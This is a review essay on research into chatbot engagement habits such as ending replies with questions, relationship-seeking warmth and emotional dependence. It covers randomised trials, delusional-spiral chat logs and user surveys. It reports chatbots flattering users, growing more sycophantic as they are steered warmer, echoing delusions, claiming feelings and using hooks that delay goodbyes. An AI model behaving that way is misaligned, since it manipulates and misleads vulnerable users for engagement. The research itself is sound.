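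Users can also be wrong about what happens to a conversation afterwards. One of Yun and colleagues' participants told the chatbot Day things about her relationship that she kept from her friends, because it could "take my secrets to the grave", but the researchers had a full transcript. Cox and colleagues' "friendly stranger" chatbot told users it would forget each conversation, but the system logged every message.

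Both were research projects with ethics approval, whereas a company's chat records can end up for sale. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and that a newly formed company offered $10 million for its app and user data, including chat logs. A judge approved the offer as the opening bid in an auction planned for 1 December, on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind the bid.

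Forty-two state attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI's user data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that, according to the attorneys general, the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, and the company had promised never to sell it. Bell (2026) reports in *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* that officials also say the sale would include explicit conversations with children. When teenagers answer more of a chatbot's questions, they add to a record that someone else may later own.

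### An invitation on every turn

None of the experiments described here compared a chatbot that invites users to say more about their own troubles on every turn with one that sometimes doesn't. The researchers also measured different things.

| Study | Length | Depth | Specificity | Truthfulness | Benefit to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Words, minutes | Kinds of personal information | Rated | No | No |
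| Jacobsen and colleagues | Messages | No | Rated | Self-rated accuracy | No |
| Tran and colleagues | Utterances | Rated | No | No | No |
| Huang and colleagues (Slack chatbots) | Set by the researchers | No | No | No | Satisfaction with the answer |
| Cox and colleagues | Words | No | No | Self-rated honesty | No |
| Yun and colleagues | Messages, hours | No | No | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Identifying details | Rated | No | No |

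Inviting people to say more seems to improve disclosure only up to a point. A few follow-up questions probably help, especially if they ask for a particular example. But a chatbot that must end every reply with an invitation will keep asking after the useful questions have run out. That point varies between conversations, so no fixed number of questions would be right for everyone.

The lack of evidence that the habit helps users is a bigger problem for its defenders. Girls who co-ruminate may tell their friends a lot that is specific, deep and true, but in Amanda Rose's research their symptoms tended to get worse. For the woman in the example, "What do you think hurt you most?" may have been a good question ten minutes into the conversation. Once she has said that she feels better and will call tomorrow, her sister is the person who most needs to hear the answer.

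## Trials of several weeks on attachment and dependence

Dependence on a chatbot takes longer than a quarter of an hour to develop. The experiments on goodbyes could measure how long a hook delayed someone's departure, but researchers have to follow people for weeks to find out whether they come to rely on a chatbot or miss it when it is gone. Several teams have done this, randomly assigning people to different chatbots, different conversation topics, or no chatbot at all. None of them varied how the chatbot ended its replies.

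The largest of these trials, run in the UK in 2025, is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In it, 3,534 adults talked to versions of one chatbot that differed in how strongly they were designed to befriend the user. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

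### Five doses of friendliness

Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot behaviour they call "relationship-seeking". A relationship-seeking chatbot uses humanlike traits, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. It also builds a relationship with the user, for example by gradually revealing more about itself and showing that it is invested in them.

The simplest way to make a chatbot friendlier is to tell it to be friendly in the system prompt. But users can undo that by asking it to behave differently, and "be fairly friendly" is not a precise amount. The researchers used a steering vector instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, known as activations, which pass through a stack of layers before the model produces its next word. A steering vector is a further list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

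new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. To find v, the researchers used nearly 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

The trials used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At 0 the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaved as its maker had trained it. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at +1 it was at its warmest. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 chatbots released from 2023 to 2025 and found that later ones tended to be more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about +0.28.

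In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic (their own emotional life or UK policy) and a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. Memory made little difference to most results.

A second trial gave 1,506 other people one session and questioned them again about a month later. People were randomly assigned within each trial, but not to one trial or the other. Comparing a month of conversations with a single session therefore provides weaker evidence than comparing doses within a trial.

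### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure of an experience, and "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other, as when a smoker craves cigarettes they no longer enjoy.

The researchers measured liking by asking participants after every conversation to rate, from 0 to 100, how likeable and how engaging the chatbot had been. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which participants reported each Friday by rating their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." This distress is mild, and people might also report it at the end of a good television series.

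In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (the two positive doses) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (the two negative doses). By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as people tired a little of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the relationship-avoiding ones. They did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful at any point in the month.

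A company that tests a friendlier chatbot for a day or two will therefore see it at its most appealing. Chai's shorter live tests could end after twelve hours. Developers who train chatbots on ratings of single conversations have the same problem, because those ratings overestimate how much people will enjoy the chatbot's warmth a month later.

### What happened to attachment

Wanting moved in the opposite direction. Averaged over the month, separation distress was 6.04 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. The table shows the effects of the chatbot's style and of the topic on four other measures, also on scales from 0 to 100.

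| Measure | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Self-disclosure | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 | +7.50 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant, though the effects of style on reliance and self-disclosure are only narrowly so. The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. The gap in reliance between emotional and political conversations widened from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth, and the gap in self-disclosure more than doubled.

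The wording of the questions makes some of these results less worrying than they sound. Of the two statements used to measure reliance, one was about wanting to discuss problems and decisions with the chatbot outside the daily conversations, which comes close to dependence. The other was about having used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice, which is normal when advice is good. People who spent a month debating policy also had less personal advice to act on. "Self-disclosure" was a rating of how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts. It did not measure the quality of disclosure, because the rating didn't cover what they shared.

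Separation distress rose in every group, by an average of 1.92 points a week, and somewhat faster at higher doses. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, so it may reflect a reaction to the approaching end more than a steadily growing attachment. Participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, and this decline was also faster at higher doses. In a deepening friendship, one would expect people to miss each other more and feel better understood.

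### More is not always stronger

With many addictive drugs, a larger dose brings more dependence. Kirk and colleagues found a curve instead. They fitted their results with an equation of this form:

outcome = a + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

For liking and for most measures of attachment, b₁ was positive and the higher-power terms were negative, so the outcome rose with the dose at first and then fell. Engagement, attachment, the sense that the chatbot was a friend and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at +0.5. At +1, people found the chatbot off-putting. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at robots that look almost human.

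This suggests that a manipulative chatbot need not act needy. A companion that declares its love every evening may win less attachment than one that shows friendly interest. Similarly, in De Freitas's experiments, the message in which the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm provoked hostility, while the mild "one more thing" kept people in the conversation longest.

A developer can produce attachment without aiming for it, because people became most attached at the dose they found most engaging. A company that adjusts its chatbot to suit its users' tastes will end up close to that dose, and the typical 2025 model was already nearer to +0.5 than to any of the other four doses.

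### Saying goodbye to a chatbot that will be switched off

Because people can misreport their feelings, Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. The pay was the same either way, so those who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money.

Forty-four per cent of participants said goodbye to the chatbot. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who didn't, which suggests that the weekly question measured something real. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session, so politeness alone probably doesn't explain the goodbyes.

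The effect of the chatbot's style on whether people said goodbye was less clear. Goodbyes were most common at moderate doses but also fairly common at the coldest, and overall the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses.

The researchers also looked at individuals. For each person they estimated whether liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, and Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a possible sign of dependence in the making. They express the added risk as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology:

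number needed to harm = 1 / (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

For every 23 people who used a warm, relationship-seeking version rather than a cold one, one more person showed the pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. When people who talked about their feelings with a warm chatbot were compared with those who talked about politics with a cold one, the difference was one more person for every 11, or about 9 percentage points.

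These figures probably overstate the danger. The classification depends only on the direction of change, so someone whose sadness rose slightly while their ratings fell slightly counts the same as someone in real difficulty. The jump in sadness in the final week would also have moved people into the group whose wanting rose. Participants were also paid to keep coming back, whereas outside a trial, many people who enjoyed a chatbot less each week would stop using it.

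### No gain in wellbeing

Kirk and colleagues gave people standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, and combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score. The warm versions made no detectable difference to either score. They put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, by 2.53 points out of 100 compared with the cold versions, but this benefit shrank as the weeks passed.

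People who discussed their feelings for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The single-session trial suggests that this gap came from a small benefit of discussing politics rather than from harm. Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, those who discussed politics for a month were a little better off, and those who discussed their feelings were no worse off. The researchers describe this as an opportunity cost, but the conclusion is tentative because people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

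The finding still matters for closing invitations, because a chatbot's questions influence what a conversation is about. In the example of the woman who quarrelled with her sister, "What do you think hurt you most about what she said?" turns the conversation from tomorrow's phone call back to her feelings. If a chatbot asks such questions often, more of its conversations will resemble the emotional ones in the trial, in which people came to rely on it more without feeling better.

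### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI had already run a trial of similar length in the United States (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The personal and non-personal groups got a new starting prompt each day, while the open-ended group could talk about anything. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

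The revised paper reports that no assigned condition significantly affected any of these outcomes. An engaging voice didn't make people more dependent than plain text did, and neither did personal conversations. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their group. People who trusted the chatbot more or found it more appealing as company also tended to be more dependent on it.

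The first version of the paper, released in March 2025, reported differences between the groups. According to OpenAI's summary at the time, personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less dependence. Non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. This suggested that asking a chatbot for recipes could be more habit-forming than confiding in it. The researchers' revision no longer supports these findings.

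This trial could easily have missed small differences because its three modes and three conversation types split participants into nine groups of about 109 people each. Kirk and colleagues' larger trial had almost 1,000 people on each type of topic, so it could detect effects that this one would have missed.

A later analysis did find that the type of conversation mattered for a different outcome. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked whether participants in the 981-person study would prefer to discuss personal matters with a human or an AI. Over the month, daily conversations moved people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) gives figures for the same three conversation types:

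| Assigned conversations | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Almost no change | Almost no change |

A growing preference for a chatbot over other people could be an early step towards emotional dependence, which includes neglecting other support. But the preference is not itself dependence, and a person can reasonably learn from experience that a chatbot is good to talk to. Much less contact could also change people's preferences. In two further experiments by Shi and colleagues, a five-minute conversation with an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had asked for a human and been given the AI instead.

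### When users choose how long to talk

The best-known result of the MIT and OpenAI trial is the link between heavier use and worse outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned modes and conversation types, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the first five minutes. The link is therefore a correlation, although people often cite it as though it came from random assignment.

When heavy users end a trial with bad outcomes, their chatbot use may not be the cause. For example, one person in a group might have an uneventful month and talk to ChatGPT for the required five minutes, while another, whose marriage is ending, talks for an hour every night. At the end of the month, the second person is lonelier, sees fewer people and depends on the chatbot more, but the divorce could have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness. Comparing how lonely each of them was at the start doesn't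 solve this, because his marriage may have started to fail in the second week.

Causation could also run in both directions. A lonely person might talk to the chatbot more, go out less as a result and become lonelier. The association was also weak. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, which reviews the first version of the trial, describes the effects as statistically significant but small.

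Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly giving half the participants a chatbot that ends every reply with a question, to make them talk for longer, and the other half the same chatbot without the questions. They would then compare everyone in the first group with everyone in the second, including people who ignored the questions. If the first group talked for longer and also became more dependent, failing marriages couldn't explain the difference, because they would be about equally common in both groups.

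### A companion compared with word games

Kirk and colleagues compared one chatbot with another, and Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot. Testing whether a chatbot affects people differently from another daily pastime requires a group that does something else. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle.

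Word games were a good comparison because both groups sat alone and typed words into an app that offered something new each day, gave small rewards and advertised a subscription. Of the 183 people, 155 finished. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups in loneliness, in social health or in how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those in the UK.

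One difference was that after the first and second weeks, the Replika group agreed more strongly with statements such as "I want or need company right now", averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with about 1.5 for the word-game group. By day 21 the difference had gone. Guingrich and Graziano treat this as a desire to connect with other people, but the statements don't specify whose company. The chatbot may have made people want to be with friends, or reminded them of a need that it couldn't meet.

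People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, with feelings or a mind of its own. Those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, and mostly thought these effects were good. The researchers compared 31 participants who seemed psychologically vulnerable, because of loneliness, low self-esteem or mental health problems, with 47 who didn't. The vulnerable group reported no greater impact. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about people in crisis, because the group was small and its members were well enough to complete three weeks of daily tasks.

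Earlier trials also produced undramatic results. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study in which 118 people had seven short conversations with Mitsuku, an older chatbot, over three weeks. They liked it less and told it less about themselves over time. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a five-week trial from 2024, in which 89 people used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day to talk through personal struggles and similar matters, while another 60 carried on as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot, but neither group reported growing more dependent on it.

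### Trials that found a benefit

Some trials have found that AI companions relieve loneliness. De Freitas reviews several of them, including his own, in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In one experiment, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness in the moment more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. This seemed to be mainly because people felt heard. In a separate trial, people who used a companion daily for a week again felt less lonely after talking to it, but the relief did not build up from one day to the next.

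That pattern fits the brief lift in mood in the UK trial. It is also compatible with dependence, since people have a reason to keep returning to something that relieves a bad feeling without reducing it in the long run. Such relief can still be useful, as it can be with a painkiller.

The clearest evidence of a lasting benefit comes from a six-week trial among college students, which De Freitas also describes. Students assigned a companion designed for wellness had better emotional and general wellbeing than those who weren't, were less lonely, and felt more connected to their university. An app that strengthens such ties is doing something quite different from one that tries to keep people talking. However, the comparison group got no intervention, so part of the improvement may have come from being given something that was supposed to help.

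In a third trial in the review, people who texted daily with a randomly assigned stranger became less lonely than people who texted daily with a supportive chatbot. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had first met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

### Taking the chatbot away

By 2026 so many people used chatbots that researchers could study the question by having users stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid half of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks, and the rest for only one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

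The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. This effect is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had stopped would be less lonely about 53 times in 100. Those who stopped also met more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial ended, they were still less lonely than the others, by 0.16 standard deviations.

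Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The benefit therefore probably had little to do with breaking an emotional attachment. Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked AI for, such as a recipe. Even a chatbot that shows no warmth can apparently displace human contact because it is the easiest thing to ask.

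Zhao and colleagues also found that the people who had been using ChatGPT most each day did not gain the most from stopping, although they should have if every extra minute of use made people lonelier. People who had had an account for longer did gain more. How long people have used ChatGPT may matter more than how much they use it each day, although participants estimated their daily use themselves and may have been wrong.

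The trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn $80, compared with $5.71 for those who gave it up for one day. About 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded the people most attached to it.

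### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between these trials comes from what the researchers compared.

| Trial | What differed between groups | Time spent with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Dose of relationship-seeking, topic, memory | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, conversation type | At least 5 minutes a day |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Replika or word games | At least 10 minutes a day |
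| *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (the 2024 trial) | Assigned emotional use or usual habits | At least 10 minutes a day |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | None while abstaining |

A chatbot can seem harmless compared with word games and still create more attachment than a colder chatbot would. De Freitas found that a chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening, while Zhao and colleagues found that people who give up AI altogether become slightly less lonely. The trials also used similar names for different measures. Sadness at the end of the week, a questionnaire on problematic use and a preference for talking to AI may each reflect a different part of emotional dependence, and a trial can find a change in one without the others.

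The trials leave two gaps on the effect of prolonging conversation. The first is that relationship-seeking combines many behaviours. Kirk and colleagues don't list asking questions among them, though a chatbot will often show interest in someone by asking questions. The vector also altered behaviours they weren't trying to change. In tests over a slightly wider range of doses, the share of sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. Separation distress might have come from the jokes, the flattery, the invented feelings or the questions, and the trial can't show which.

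Critics of closing invitations suspect that the questions prolong conversations, and that longer conversations make users dependent. Kirk and colleagues could not test this because they kept every conversation to about ten minutes, whatever the chatbot asked. Keeping the length fixed did make their comparison cleaner, because it shows that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment without taking up more of the user's time.

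## Chat records and surveys of people who use chatbots heavily

Kirk and colleagues limited people to about ten minutes with a chatbot each weekday. Outside a trial nobody sets a limit, and a few people exchange thousands of messages in a single conversation. Researchers can't ethically assign anyone to use a chatbot that much, so they read the chat records of people who already do, or survey them. These methods describe heavy use well but provide much weaker evidence about what causes it.

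### Chat logs from delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, released in March 2026, is a study of the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a public appeal, and others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for such users. About half the logs involved pseudoscientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel. One person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

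Some of these people had started with ordinary requests. One asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters.

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Two people supplied nearly half of the messages. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so they could not compare these users with people who talked just as much and came to no harm.

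There were too many messages for the researchers to read closely, so they used a Gemini model to look for 28 things a message might contain, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They wrote a description of each, which they call a code. The model read each message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. The researchers counted a code as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes.

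They then checked 560 of these decisions by hand and agreed with 78% of them. Agreement varied widely between codes. The model's decisions matched the human majority's for 19 of 20 messages on whether the chatbot had expressed romantic interest, but for only 11 of 20 on whether it had told users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

### What the regression measured

To study conversation length, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each code:

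log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × code + β₂ × position + error

"Code" is 1 if the message contains the feature being studied and 0 if it doesn't. "Position" is the fraction of the conversation completed by that point. Because the outcome is a logarithm, e^β₁ gives a ratio. A ratio of 2 means that about twice as many messages followed a message with the code as followed one without it at the same position. The ratio was above 2 for romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot expressed it.

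It is tempting to conclude that romance kept people talking, but the way the researchers controlled for position makes that reading doubtful. The three quantities are tied together:

messages remaining = total length × (1 − position)

A message halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50 messages after it, and one halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500. At any given position, a message has more messages after it only if the whole conversation is longer. So the regression shows, in effect, that romantic messages tended to occur in conversations about twice as long. This could be because romance prolonged the conversations, or because people turned romantic only after talking for hours.

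The regression also doesn't control for individual users, so a few people who both flirted and had very long conversations could produce much of the pattern. According to the paper's summary, romantic messages could promote heavy use or result from it. The regression can't support the stronger claim in the paper's conclusion that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

### Nobody counted the questions

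None of the 28 codes covers questions, offers or invitations to say more, although the researchers' examples include some closing invitations. The codebook uses "Let me know if you'd like any changes!" to illustrate what does not count as encouragement. In an exchange quoted as flattery, a chatbot suggests exploring the user's idea about AI sentience more deeply because it could be huge for research. The codes cover the praise in that message but not the invitation to continue.

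These logs therefore can't yet show whether people talked longer after a closing invitation. The researchers have published their coding tool, so someone with suitable logs could add a code for these invitations and test this.

One suggestion from therapy is that a chatbot could reflect what someone has said instead of asking another question, but a chatbot that approvingly repeats a delusion may also encourage the person to go on. The researchers class reflections as a form of sycophancy. The Gemini model classified 36% of the chatbots' messages in the average log as reflections, though the hand check suggests that it over-counted them.

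### A small group with most of the emotional use

The 19 logs are not evidence of how common any of this is. Companies can study that much better because they have all their users' records. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined an analysis of ChatGPT conversations with a survey of users and the trial that OpenAI ran with MIT. The abstract released in March 2025 lists over 4 million conversations, while the full paper lists over 3 million.

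The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages, and they kept tracking anyone who had ever made the list. They compared these "power users" with a random sample of other voice users. To protect privacy, they had automated classifiers, not people, check the conversations for 25 emotional cues, such as loneliness, requests for support and pet names.

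Emotional use was very uneven, even among power users. Most cues appeared in fewer than 1% of conversations, if at all, for most of the roughly 6,000 power users in this part of the analysis. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI warns that averages for the whole platform can hide such a group. If one user in a hundred had emotional conversations half the time and the other 99 never did, the average would be only 0.5%.

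One of the classifiers recorded whether the chatbot had asked a personal question, which is the closest either set of records comes to counting invitations to keep talking. But this classifier ran only on conversations that another classifier had flagged as emotional. It also didn't distinguish questions at the end of a reply from those in the middle, or questions needed for the task from those that only kept the user talking.

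The survey drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users and other respondents gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority in either group saw it as a friend. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, although voice mode launched first on phones, so it may have missed some of the most attached users.

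Phang and colleagues also tracked the power users over time. For most, the rate of emotional cues stayed steady or fell, but for a few it kept rising. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in those people's lives had caused the increase.

### Companionship, human contact and wellbeing

Chat records seldom show how people are doing offline, so other researchers have surveyed the same people twice. *Living with AI Companions* reports on 1,182 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots.

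To estimate the path from companionship through less human contact to lower wellbeing, the researchers multiplied two associations, much as De Freitas and colleagues did for curiosity:

companionship → time with people × time with people → wellbeing = −0.14 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

People whose use of chatbots for companionship was one standard deviation higher spent 0.14 standard deviations less time with others in person. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of −0.02 between companionship use and wellbeing, which is statistically significant but very small. Even if both links were causal, an effect of that size would be too small to notice in one person.

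The researchers found paths of the same size for self-disclosure and for what they call interaction intensity. The self-disclosure measure covered only how comfortable people felt opening up, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The intensity measure combined daily hours with statements such as "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available", so someone could score high through attachment as well as long use.

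Another weakness is that, although the study lasted a year, the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside companionship use and wellbeing. Low mood could therefore have come first and led people both to see less of their friends and to turn to a chatbot.

The study also lost 62.9% of its participants, mainly because about six in ten of the original group had left Prolific, the website through which the researchers had recruited them. But people who had used chatbots more intensely at the start were less likely to return, and so were people with higher wellbeing. The researchers applied a standard statistical correction, but it can't recover what happened to the heavy users who dropped out, and this question is mostly about them.

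### How often, how long and what for

"Heavy use" can mean long sessions or frequent ones, and a closing invitation directly increases session length but not frequency. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked about both in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, a survey of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general assistants at least once a week. They recruited respondents through Prolific and a newsletter for interns. Of the 290, 74 agreed that they felt dependent on AI chatbots.

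Four questions about time covered how long ago people had started using chatbots, how often they used them, how long each session lasted, and whether their use had changed. Of these, only the answers about frequency and change in use differed between people who felt dependent and the rest. The table gives the median answers to those two questions and two others on which the groups differed.

| Question | Felt dependent | Did not |
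|---|---|---|
| How often they used chatbots | Several times a day | Several times a week |
| Change in use over time | Increased a lot | Increased a little |
| "I use AI chatbots to manage my feelings" | Somewhat disagree | Strongly disagree |
| Effect of the chatbot's validation or support on their use | Somewhat increased it | No effect |

Validation was the only one of 15 design features that distinguished the groups. It was also common in the delusional logs. In the average log, the Gemini model classified 65% of the chatbots' messages as containing praise or encouragement.

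Milton and colleagues counted a difference between the groups only if it was larger than 0.7 standard deviations, a demanding standard that a moderate link between long sessions and feeling dependent would not have met. The study shows that frequency was the stronger marker, but it does not rule out a link with session length.

Most of these young people talked about schoolwork, decisions and code rather than emotional dependence. One felt the need to consult a chatbot before making any decision. Another, a programmer, had noticed their coding skills beginning to "atrophy". Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, and the typical answer in both groups to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was strong disagreement.

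It makes sense that frequency would be a better sign of this kind of reliance than session length. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister talks to a chatbot for ninety minutes one evening, then calls her sister and doesn't open the app again for a week. Another woman has a dozen two-minute chats a day, asking the chatbot to check every text she sends to her sister. The second woman can't manage without the chatbot, even though she never has a long session. Laws that schedule break reminders by session time would interrupt only the first woman.

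A closing invitation might still indirectly affect how often people use a chatbot, if having longer conversations gets them into the habit of coming back. Chai's results give some reason to doubt this, since the reward model that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at improving retention.

Why people use a chatbot may matter more than how often. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (November 2026) followed up 114 adults a year after the five-week 2024 trial of emotional chatbot use and measured problematic use with a version of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale.

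People who had been more strongly motivated to use AI in 2024, whatever their reason, reported more problematic use in 2025. The researchers estimated that using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties might account for about 60% of that link, and frequency of use for about 18%. The two figures come from separate calculations and overlap. Emotional use accounted for most of the link even among people who had wanted AI for practical purposes, which suggests that starting with a practical purpose offers little protection if someone's use later becomes emotional. The analysis did not include session length.

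This result may be partly circular, because the problematic-use scale includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to using it to manage feelings. Someone who does so will tend to score high on both measures. Severe problems were also rare. Only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint of the scale, and nobody's average answer reached "somewhat agree". The people who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental health condition, so the follow-up probably missed some of those at greatest risk.

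### Which came first

Reverse causation is a problem for all these studies, as it is for the usage figures in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Loneliness may lead people to talk to chatbots for longer, so a survey could find that heavy users are lonely even if the chatbots did them no harm.

Reverse causation can also occur within a conversation. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a long and intimate exchange makes another intimate reply more likely. In the delusional logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. The chatbot was often responding, at least in part, to the user's advances, and both may have been responding to the earlier conversation.

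*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* followed 114 people over time. Those who were lonelier in 2024 did not report more problematic use in 2025 (a correlation of .03), but those who were lonelier in 2025 did (.29). This is some evidence against the idea that lonely people become problem users, though a study this small can easily miss a modest effect. It also doesn't establish that chatbots made anyone lonely, because a bad year could have caused both the loneliness and the problematic use.

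One comparison in the same study largely avoids the problem, because the 2024 trial had assigned people either to have emotional conversations or to keep their usual habits. A year later, the two groups did not differ reliably in problematic use or loneliness. People who seek emotional support from a chatbot may differ from people assigned to try it, which could explain much of the link between emotional use and later problems. However, the groups were small and the trial lasted only five weeks.

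If researchers labeled the replies in chat logs that end by inviting the user to continue, they could mistake a result of long conversations for a cause. A chatbot that ends every second reply with a question will ask 5 questions in a conversation with 10 replies and 50 in one with 100, whether the chatbot or the user is prolonging it. A fairer analysis would compare what happened after replies with and without a question, for the same user at similar moments.

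A change that users didn't choose, such as OpenAI's March 2026 update to reduce teasers, would provide a stronger test. If conversations became shorter on the day of the update, a change in loneliness would be an unlikely explanation, because users wouldn't all become less lonely in one day. OpenAI has the records to compare conversations before and after the update, though the update may also have changed other things that affect their length.

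### What records can show that experiments cannot

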